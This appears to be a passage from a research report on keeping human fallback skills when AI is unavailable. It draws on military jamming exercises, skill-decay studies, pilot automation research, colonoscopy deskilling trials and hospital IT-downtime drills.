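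Electronic attack is now a normal part of Red Flag exercises. *325th FW leads RF-Nellis 26-1* (Chevalier, 2026) reports that the February 2026 exercise at Nellis combined air, ground, space and electronic threats. British and Australian forces took part, and one British airman told Axios, "We've all been shot down at Red Flag before" (*Inside Red Flag*, 2026). Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *A unique RED FLAG-Alaska* reports that organisers of the August 2026 exercise used jamming and other non-destructive attacks to produce what their team leader called "realistic degradations". Most of these accounts come from military press offices. They are good evidence that the Air Force brought jamming back to the exercises and kept it, but they provide little evidence of how well crews cope.

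### The Army's space training and one brigade that improved

A standard US infantry brigade has more than 2,500 pieces of equipment that depend on satellites, according to *Denied, Degraded, Disrupted* (Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge, 2018). The paper describes the Army's programme for working in what the Army calls a denied, degraded and disrupted space operational environment. Each unit is supposed to write down and rehearse a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency way of doing every important task. If a satellite link fails, for instance, soldiers might try another satellite, then ground-based radio, then a landline, and finally a runner.

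For years the programme seems to have had little effect on visiting brigades. In 2018 the Army published a handbook of lessons from its training centres, urging units to encrypt their equipment, report interference and learn what threatened their satellites. Beemer, who trains brigades at the National Training Center, writes that the final reviews of all nine brigades that came in 2024 contained nearly identical recommendations. Even units that returned the following year often repeated their mistakes.

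Lessons can also arrive too late to help other units. Leinberger compares two brigades from the same base that visited the National Training Center in 2016. The first had trouble with its communications in January and February, and the second had similar trouble in May. The first brigade didn't publish its review until August.

A brigade known as Greywolf did better. It had struggled with jamming on an earlier visit and was due back ten months later, so its officers asked for help. Space trainers gave the senior staff a 90-minute lesson in December 2024 and brought jammers to the brigade's own exercise in Texas the following month. At first, company leaders there didn't notice that they had lost GPS, because each company's run through the course was too short. The trainers then began showing team leaders what jamming did to their receivers before their runs.

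At the National Training Center that spring, Greywolf recognised the interference, reported it and moved to other channels. It also located several jammers and notionally destroyed them. Senior trainers normally check halfway through whether jamming is preventing a unit from meeting its training objectives. This time the exercise commander asked Blackhorse to find new ways to make the exercise harder.

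Beemer helped teach the brigade, so she isn't a neutral judge, and Greywolf had also gained experience from its first visit. Still, the improvement is encouraging because it took fairly little teaching. The brigade mostly got better at keeping electronic systems working or switching to others, which is closer to substitution than to human takeover. This doesn't show that it could manage with paper maps and runners.

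### Partial and deceptive failures

Spencer Waters, a Marine Corps pilot, argues in the Marine Corps Gazette (2022) that training for a total loss of GPS leaves out the more difficult cases. A total loss is obvious, but real jamming comes and goes, and it may affect one piece of equipment more than another. Spoofing is worse, because the receiver still shows a position, but a wrong one. Waters asks how a Marine is supposed to recognise this and decide not to trust the instruments.

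GPS provides precise time as well as position, and some radios, radars and other systems use that time to stay synchronised. Interference can therefore cause faults in equipment that people may not realise depends on satellites.

In 2022, Marine Corps training manuals covered little about operating under jamming or lost communications. Helicopter crews learned to navigate without GPS on basic low-level flights, and the manual for one fighter included jamming in an advanced course. Simulators could in principle have provided the missing training, but they reproduced jamming so poorly that training officers often just switched the GPS off.

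Waters gives no test results, but the Army's experience supports the argument. The units Blackman watched missed most of the GPS jamming, and the company leaders in Texas missed all of it in the early runs. Both groups would presumably do worse against a false signal designed to look right.

Staff who have practised only with an AI system switched off may still not notice when it is running and giving wrong answers. An exercise could cover both situations by feeding them some false outputs before the shutdown and recording how long they take to object.

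### What the exercises cost

Kaminski said that training for degraded conditions was "not a high-cost thing to do" but had a high opportunity cost, because it only worked if senior leaders were there. Waters calls live training of this kind expensive, uncommon and complex. They probably had different exercises in mind, since Kaminski was mainly worried about headquarters and Waters about jamming aircraft in flight. Neither gives a dollar figure.

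Live jamming is difficult mostly because it affects other people. GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and a jammer can disrupt an airliner's receiver as well as a Marine's. Before an exercise, organisers have to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), local emergency services and agricultural agencies. They mostly use ranges in the western United States, where there is less civilian air traffic, but the FAA still sometimes calls during training to ask for a "stop buzzer", which means switching the jammers off. Range managers also limit the jammers' power and running time, so crews may think jamming is milder than it is.

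In August 2023 the U.S. Army filled part of White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico with live jamming of a kind few places can offer. British soldiers ran land navigation trials during the experiment, and Canada and Australia sent observers. *Army conducts fifth annual Positioning, Navigation and Timing Assessment Experiment* (Winkler, 2023) quotes an American electronic warfare technician who took part: "This is training I can't recreate at my home station."

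Exercises also need a lot of staff. The US Space Force's Space Flag exercise in December 2025 had over 400 players and nearly 300 people running it, according to Blice in *Space Flag 26-1 expands, advances electromagnetic warfare tactics*. Arranging the jamming was only part of the organisers' work.

The Air Force dropped electronic warfare from Red Flag because it displaced other training. Beemer's answer is to "adapt, don't add" by putting jamming into exercises that are already planned. This saves calendar time, but the unit may learn less of what else the exercise was meant to teach, so trainers at the National Training Center keep checking for this.

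An organisation practising without AI would avoid most of the burdens of using a military range, since it can suspend its own staff's access to AI without affecting aircraft. It would still need people to run the exercise and managers who stayed throughout. If the exercise used real work, the organisation would also have to decide beforehand which customers could wait.

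## How quickly unused skills fade

To measure skill decay, researchers have to test the same people at least twice, once when they finish training and again after a known gap. The high failure rate in the US Army's 2022 land navigation test therefore did not show how much skill soldiers had lost. Studies that do test people twice report results ranging from about half a class losing the skill within a month to no clear loss after a year, and much of the difference comes from the kind of task.

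### What soldiers forget

Some of the steepest losses involve computer procedures. *Digital Procedural Skill Retention for Selected M1A2 Tank Inter-Vehicular Information System* reports on 28 soldiers who learned to use a terminal that sends maps and reports between tanks. Between a test straight after the lessons and another 30 days later, the number who could create and send a map overlay fell by 52 per cent, and the number who could create and send a report fell by 23 per cent. The soldiers had the same teaching and the same month off for both, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. People with years of practice would probably have kept more than these soldiers, who had only just learned the procedures.

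There was little other evidence on such skills. In *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) studied 54 infantry captains who had taken a two-day course on a similar system. They noted that people commonly believed digital skills fade quickly but had little data on how quickly.

The US Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn, looked for features that make a task easy to forget. One is the number of steps, since a soldier who must remember twenty steps in order can fail by forgetting one. A job aid such as a printed checklist removes much of the need to remember them. A time limit makes forgetting more serious, because it leaves no time to work out a missing step. People who stop practising after their first correct attempt also forget sooner than people who carry on until the steps come easily.

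The Army's Individual Ready Reserve consists mostly of former soldiers who don't train regularly with a unit but whom the Army can recall. When it recalled infantrymen from this reserve, most did well in refresher training, and instructors saw little apparent decay in their basic skills. Men who had recently been on active duty did better, as did those who had practised a particular task more recently or more often. General aptitude made only a slight difference.

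These results are encouraging for an organisation that might call back retired staff. But the instructors scored the infantrymen during refresher training, so the scores probably include some relearning and are less informative about how the men would have performed when they first returned.

### What the averages mean

A meta-analysis pools many studies by converting their results to a common scale. Researchers on skill decay usually use an effect size called d:

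d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

A d of −1 means that the average score has dropped by one standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

A 1998 meta-analysis combined 189 results from 53 articles. The effect size, d, was −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap would do worse than about 92 per cent of people who had just finished the training.

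That is a large loss, but it doesn't mean people forget 92 per cent of what they knew. If everyone leaves training with nearly the same score, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations may be only a few marks. A benefits agency couldn't use d to work out how many claims an out-of-practice clerk would process in a day, so it would have to test its own clerks.

The 1998 analysis also found that people retained physical tasks better than mental ones, tasks that depend on speed better than tasks that depend on accuracy, and real tasks better than tasks invented for a laboratory. Assessing a benefits claim is mental work that depends on accuracy, so clerks would probably forget it faster than a physical skill, though it is also a real task, which should slow the forgetting.

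A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, links greater skill loss to longer gaps in practice, heavier mental demands and "closed-loop" tasks. Closed-loop tasks, such as a pre-flight check, have a definite beginning and end, unlike continuous tasks such as steering. Decay on complex tasks was only modest, and other factors were unlikely to change it much. Decay on simpler tasks varied more with circumstances. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that the skills for its most difficult work will fade first.

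Estimates of average skill loss are less reliable for long gaps in practice than for short ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. An organisation that adopted AI five years ago has a far longer gap than most of those studies covered.

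Laboratory researchers can also stop people from practising at all during the gap, but staff who check an AI system's work still see cases every day. Airline pilots have similarly spent decades supervising machines that do most of the flying.

### Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying altogether, and tested them again after four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had lost much more of their mental skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

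In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the same difference in the rules for American pilots. Pilots can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots through a session of about five hours in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out routine requests but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

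#### Steering the aircraft

The pilots followed a programmed route, first with the autopilot on and then by hand. They had a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, in some runs but not others. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off.

The pilots still managed fairly well. On arrival with the autopilot and flight director both off, they strayed from course on one of 48 assignments and missed seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. On autopilot they missed four speeds and one altitude, and these differences were small enough to be chance. They did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away, which is a busy moment. There they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds when flying by hand, with or without the flight director.

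#### Knowing where the aircraft is

The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons early in their careers, but none had practised with them recently. The table shows how many made a significant error on each task.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
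| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could work the radios, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made no errors on the navigation tasks.

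#### Noticing a false reading

Finally, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and gave the pilots false altimeter readings. All 16 said something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the cockpit's other altimeters. Twelve followed the false reading until they had left their assigned altitude.

When the airspeed indicators failed, 15 of the 16 pilots kept flying until the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of the pilots set off this warning between four and 13 times. This supports Marine pilot Spencer Waters's concern that a false signal is harder to handle than a missing one.

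Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airlines' regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. An organisation that runs the same no-AI exercise every year could easily make its staff good at that exercise without preparing them much for other situations.

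#### Whether watching counts as practice

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so wandering thoughts account statistically for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots.

Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who actively follow the automation keep more of their skill, though attentive people may simply navigate better. They also warn that people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails, so in either case telling staff to supervise an AI system closely is unlikely to replace practice.

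The experiment doesn't measure how much skill these pilots had lost, because it had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation. But they had all once been trained on the beacons, and forgetting is the most likely reason that experienced pilots made such basic mistakes.

Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and many airlines allow it. The simulator results suggest that this addresses only part of the problem, because a pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director and letting the computer track the route isn't practising the skills that had faded most. Casner and colleagues recommend some practice without the flight director and more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, perhaps on cheaper computer-based simulators.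 Similarly, an office exercise in which staff write the decision letters but the AI still makes the decisions wouldn't give staff practice in making those decisions.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

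Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then worked with or without the tool depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

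Endoscopists' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. With AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, which was still below the unaided rate before AI.

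#### Objections to the Polish study

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Some of the extra colonoscopies probably replaced screening rather than adding to the doctors' workload. But the patients may have changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have distorted the result. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

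Another objection, made in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that skill loss is hard to square with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced growths. The first point is weaker than it looks, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the study was too small to rule out chance. That fall of about 20 per cent is almost the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change at all, so if the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mostly less serious growths.

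The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The study's figures support this, since they show very little disuse. After the tool arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and they did 734 with it, fewer than 40 per doctor. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less carefully when there isn't one, without having forgotten how to search.

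If the fall was real, it suggests that a little practice may not be enough, because these doctors were regularly practising without AI. The fall might also be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill, since a three-month habit may not take long to break.

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable explanation, that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend "deliberate AI-off practice" and separate records of performance with and without AI.

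In a reply published with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three researchers from the Polish study described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for well-designed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

#### Norway and Japan found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study, planned in advance, that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure this time was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

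| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but they kept no clear benefit afterward once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors had each done about 180 colonoscopies with AI, far more than the doctors in the Polish study, so their results are a better test of whether regular use erodes skill.

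The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which AI helps most to detect and which doctors who had come to rely on it might miss most often. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

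*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, and the study compared 4,712 patients matched for similar characteristics. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept a higher rate without AI, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

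In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East also note that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in more than twice as large a share of patients when they worked without AI. Henry and East suggest that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team points to the small numbers, 31 cancers against 16, and to the size of the tumours, which averaged about two centimetres and were unlikely to escape notice with or without AI. The team attributes the difference to patient groups being less well matched than they seemed. The dispute is about harm while AI is in use, so it doesn't undermine the finding that unaided detection held up.

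A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the three studies suggest that a rapid, general loss of skill is unlikely among experienced colonoscopists. They provide little evidence about work that AI takes over completely, because all these doctors still held the instrument and looked at the screen.

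### Students and programmers

Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested whether people learn with AI, rather than whether they forget. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the clearest result, from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some students practised with a chatbot that would give them answers. They scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in an exam that everyone took unaided. Other students used a chatbot designed to make them work through the problems. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, and did no worse in the exam.

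*Brainrot* (2026) summarises a smaller experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly faster.

These losses may be avoidable. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people whose AI assistant gave them feedback on when to rely on it did about as well in an unaided test as people who had never had AI. The feedback seems to have prevented harm without adding any skill. Tsipursky also cites a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI help.

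High practice scores were a poor guide to what the students could do alone. An employer who judges junior staff by the work they produce with AI would likewise misjudge what they can do without it, and would find out only when the AI was off.

### How often to practise

No single interval suits every task. Many of the tank soldiers lost a new computer procedure within 30 days, and the pilots in the 1971 study lost much of their mental skill within four months. But Boet and colleagues, cited by Casner and colleagues, reported in 2011 that people retained complex medical procedures for at least a year after one session on a realistic simulator. American aviation rules allow six months for instrument flying.

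For office work that has many steps, requires strict accuracy and lacks a good checklist, a yearly exercise is probably too rare. Every three or four months is a reasonable starting point, though this is a guess from studies of other work. The organisation could adjust the interval by testing staff at the start of each exercise, before they can refresh their memories. It could shorten the interval if too many fall below the minimum standard, or lengthen it if nearly everyone passes comfortably.

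Practice may not work as well as it should. Mori told Scientific American in 2026, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." Good evidence shows that people forget less when they practise more, but the studies of AI users have not yet tested a regular programme of work without AI.

### Relearning a skill and learning it for the first time

People who have forgotten a skill usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. Psychologists measure the advantage as savings:

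savings = (time to learn at first − time to relearn) / time to learn at first

Suppose a clerk took ten weeks to learn to assess claims and, after several years of using AI, needs two weeks to get back to the same standard. Relearning takes 80 per cent less time than the original training did. The clerk might fail a test on the first morning without AI but still retain most of the original training, which a short refresher can recover.

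How much this helps depends on how soon the work has to resume. A service that people need within hours has to rely on what staff can do without retraining. If the work can wait two weeks, the organisation can let skills fade further and retrain people when the interruption begins, provided it still has teachers and materials. For reservists, Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986) similarly recommended in *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options* that planners consider the time available and what other forces they could use.

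Recruits who joined after the AI arrived have no earlier learning to speed up their retraining. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill that somebody once had. It describes deskilling as the easiest to treat of the harms it discusses, at least in principle, because the remedy is to bring back the practice. Deskilling is also the easiest to detect, because earlier assessments show that the person used to be competent. Recruits have no such assessments, so an employer may not notice that they lack the skill.

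A short refresher won't help these recruits much. They need the full course, including supervised work on real cases, and their teachers will have to be people who learned the job before AI. In Park, Kim and Han's simulation, skill recovers very slowly from near zero, which describes an office full of recruits more realistically than one whose staff are just out of practice.

Employers may be reluctant to pay for the training if a competitor might hire the workers they train. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how much to keep its workers engaged in tasks that AI could do, and shows that the chance of workers moving elsewhere changes both how much engagement the firm chooses and which workers get it.

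Staff turnover therefore matters as much as the passage of time. If a department replaces a tenth of its staff each year, then five years after it adopts AI, about 41 per cent of its staff will have joined since then, assuming that newcomers and longer-serving staff are equally likely to leave (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Averaging all the scores in an exercise would hide the difference between the two groups. The department would do better to record each group's scores separately, and to have experienced staff teach the newcomers while enough experienced staff remain.

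## Hospital drills without computers

Hospitals must keep treating patients when their computers fail, so many practise for "downtime", when staff have to work without the electronic system that normally holds each patient's history, orders and test results. These drills are probably the closest civilian counterpart to a no-AI exercise, because doctors, nurses, laboratories and managers all lose the same tools at once.

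### Operation Unplugged

Johns Hopkins Medicine, which runs six hospitals and many clinics around Baltimore and Washington, began holding such drills after a real failure. On 14 October 2016 it lost many of its systems for several hours, including the central screens that let maternity nurses watch babies' heartbeats from outside the room. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *When Technology Fails* (2017) describes the first of several planned exercises, held the following January, in which about 250 leaders and computer specialists spent most of a day talking through an imaginary power failure at a data centre.

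Operation Unplugged, presumably one of the later drills, was much larger. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's undated *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*, 600 people took part and more than 40 command centres opened. In the scenario, computer staff noticed suspicious activity and cut every connection to the internet. Hopkins only simulated this outage, and nothing in the account suggests that staff lost the systems they were using for real patients. The simulated outage continued into at least a third day, but the account doesn't give the length of the drill itself.

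Participants had more than four months' notice, which they used to print phone and fax numbers, back up patient records and decide when to use overhead paging and other alerts. Most of the paperwork described was for this preparation, and the drill seems to have tested managers in command centres more than nurses writing charts by hand.

It still exposed several gaps. Sibley Memorial Hospital had trouble with nurse staffing, surgical scheduling and reaching physicians, and participants asked for a list of every physician's mobile number. Another hospital, Johns Hopkins Bayview, found that it needed a plan for extra staff during a long outage and the recovery. At the group's community clinics, managers had to decide whether it was safe to see patients on the third day, when test results were piling up where doctors couldn't read them.

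A missing phone list, unlike a shortage of nurses, costs almost nothing to fix. The clinics' problem arose because the outage lasted so long, so an exercise covering only the first few hours would not have revealed it.

### Switching off a real network

In June 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, shut down the network at one clinic and one dental office for a drill. *Test Your Cyber Readiness in Real Time* (Saruwatari and Galey, 2024) describes how 63 clinicians and other staff then worked for three and a half hours with 20 volunteers acting as patients. About 140 people took part from command centres. Planning had begun in January.

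Technicians isolated the network within five minutes, and staff kept care going with checklists and a read-only copy of the records. But some clinicians couldn't open the copy, and the checklists left out some kinds of care. In a simulated outage, everyone might have assumed that the copy worked. *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready*, from Yale New Haven Health, another American health system, reports that inspectors visiting wards found backup computers unplugged from their emergency power sockets, moved without notice or missing parts.

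The university hospital in Ulm, Germany, simulated a total computer failure on 17 May 2022, compressing 72 hours of events into three hours. One or two people from each department helped to plan the exercise, and their colleagues took part unprepared. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the eight months of preparation mattered more than the exercise itself. At the start, one of 60 units had a written plan for a computer outage. By the end, nearly nine in ten did. Even so, participants rated the hospital's preparations at only 34 out of 100.

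Pfenninger and colleagues estimated that departments' output would fall to between a quarter and a third of normal. If patients needed at least half of normal output, departments would fall short by between a sixth and a quarter of normal output. The blood bank coped best because it still worked mainly on paper, so its staff used their fallback every day.

### From the loss of the system to the last paper record

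Bayview's downtime procedure shows what staff are supposed to do. As Stein and Godwin (2018), in *Code Yellow*, describe it, the main steps are as follows:

1. Technical and clinical leaders establish when the fault began and how far it reaches, and tell other departments within 15 minutes that there is a problem.
2. They set an alert level. Level 4 means that one supporting system is down, level 3 the main record system, level 2 the whole network, and level 1 the network plus such things as telephones. At the two most serious levels the hospital opens a command centre, and people walk round the wards with news.
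3. Ward staff go to a backup computer, which holds recent patient lists and clinical reports and has its own printer.
4. They order urgent tests on pre-printed forms, identify each patient in two ways and label the samples by hand or from a stock of downtime labels. The laboratory faxes the results to the number on the form. If nobody wrote a number, no results arrive.
5. When the system returns, staff type the paper records into it in the right order.

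People often delay the switch to paper because they expect the computers to come back soon, much as artillery crews kept trying to fix their GPS. Stein and Godwin warn against being "half in/half out", since late paperwork delays care.

The last step can take longer than the outage, because staff have to enter the backlog while new patients keep arriving. If a ward produces r records an hour, the outage lasts T hours and staff can enter at most c records an hour, then

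time to clear the backlog = (r × T) / (c − r)

Suppose a ward produces 100 records an hour and its staff can enter 125 an hour. An eight-hour outage leaves 800 paper records. Staff can clear only 25 of them an hour on top of the new ones, so they need 32 hours, four times the length of the outage. With no spare capacity, they would never catch up. This calculation overstates the backlog if the hospital cancels appointments, since there will be less to record.

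Access rights can slow this work further. At Bayview, a nurse can't enter a doctor's charges, so spare nurses can't do all of it. Stein and Godwin list people, space, workstations and money as problems after any outage of more than eight hours. During Operation Unplugged, the community clinics considered hiring temporary staff or requiring overtime for this work.

### How real outages differ

In a real failure, as with jamming, somebody first has to work out what has gone wrong. During an unplanned eight-hour outage at King's College Hospital in London, the intensive care unit followed its plan and switched to paper. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* that the network failed only in patches and the wider hospital had no general plan, so it took longer to find out whether the network or a server was at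 fault.

Real outages also force hospitals to turn people away. In Operation Unplugged, Sibley's technology director said the hospital had been able to continue normal operations. In 2026 a real computer fault closed Sibley and two other Hopkins hospitals to most ambulances on two successive days, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. They still accepted walk-in patients and critical cases. Diverting ambulances may have been the safest choice, so this doesn't prove that the drill failed, but it affected patients in a way that no simulation had.

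Cyberattacks can close clinics as well as the emergency entrance. Southwick (2026) reports in *Cyberattack of Mississippi health system closes clinics, delays surgeries* that the University of Mississippi Medical Center shut all its clinics across the state in February 2026. An organisation that stops part of its service has not achieved human takeover of that part, though it may still provide the minimum service.

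In February 2024, more than 100 Romanian hospitals disconnected from the internet when ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, spread through a widely used medical program. Tidy (2026), in *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*, quotes a Bucharest doctor who said staff devised an offline way to register patients once they saw that repairs would be slow. Some doctors said it helped that Romania had gone digital fairly recently. That advantage will shrink as staff who remember working on paper retire.

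### Deaths and delays during ransomware attacks

The best evidence on harm comes from American hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to study patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. The attack couldn't have influenced the hospital's choice of which of these patients to admit.

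These patients can't simply be compared with earlier ones, since people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. The study therefore used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the death rate at attacked hospitals, and B is the death rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients in hospital when the attack began, and 0 marks those whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. Subtracting the change at the comparison hospitals removes the part of the change at the attacked hospitals that would have occurred without an attack.

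The attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, from an average of about 3.7 per cent. That is roughly one extra death for every 75 patients. The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives the relative increase as 34 to 38 per cent. It also reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

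The size of the mortality effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, reported an increase of only 0.77 points in one comparison, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway. The effect was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks known to have diverted ambulances or delayed care.

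Ulm's estimate that output would drop by at least two-thirds is much larger than the American fall in patient numbers, but it assumes a total failure, whereas the American average includes attacks that caused little disruption. Patient numbers also do not fully reflect lost services. McGlave and colleagues found that outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44 per cent in the first week.

A very short outage may do less harm. Researchers found no change in mortality when the WannaCry attack hit British hospitals in 2017, but the attack was stopped in less than a day.

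#### Patients who went elsewhere

Neighbouring hospitals took nearly all the emergency patients displaced by the American attacks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on two emergency departments in San Diego after an attack disrupted four nearby hospitals for a month in 2021. Each column covers four weeks.

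| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Across the county, hospitals' combined time on ambulance diversion rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47. The neighbouring departments scanned stroke patients as quickly as before. The study had no comparison group, and visits stayed fairly high afterwards, so the attack may not explain all of the increase.

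Evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise among patients already admitted there. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent at hospitals near an attacked one. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 per cent, so the figure may be based on very few patients.

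Sending patients to a hospital with working computers resembles substitution, and it helps less where the next hospital is far away. Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones. The measured deaths and delays therefore come mostly from outages where help was nearby, whereas a shutdown of all comparable AI could leave organisations with no such help.

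### No direct evidence that drills reduce harm

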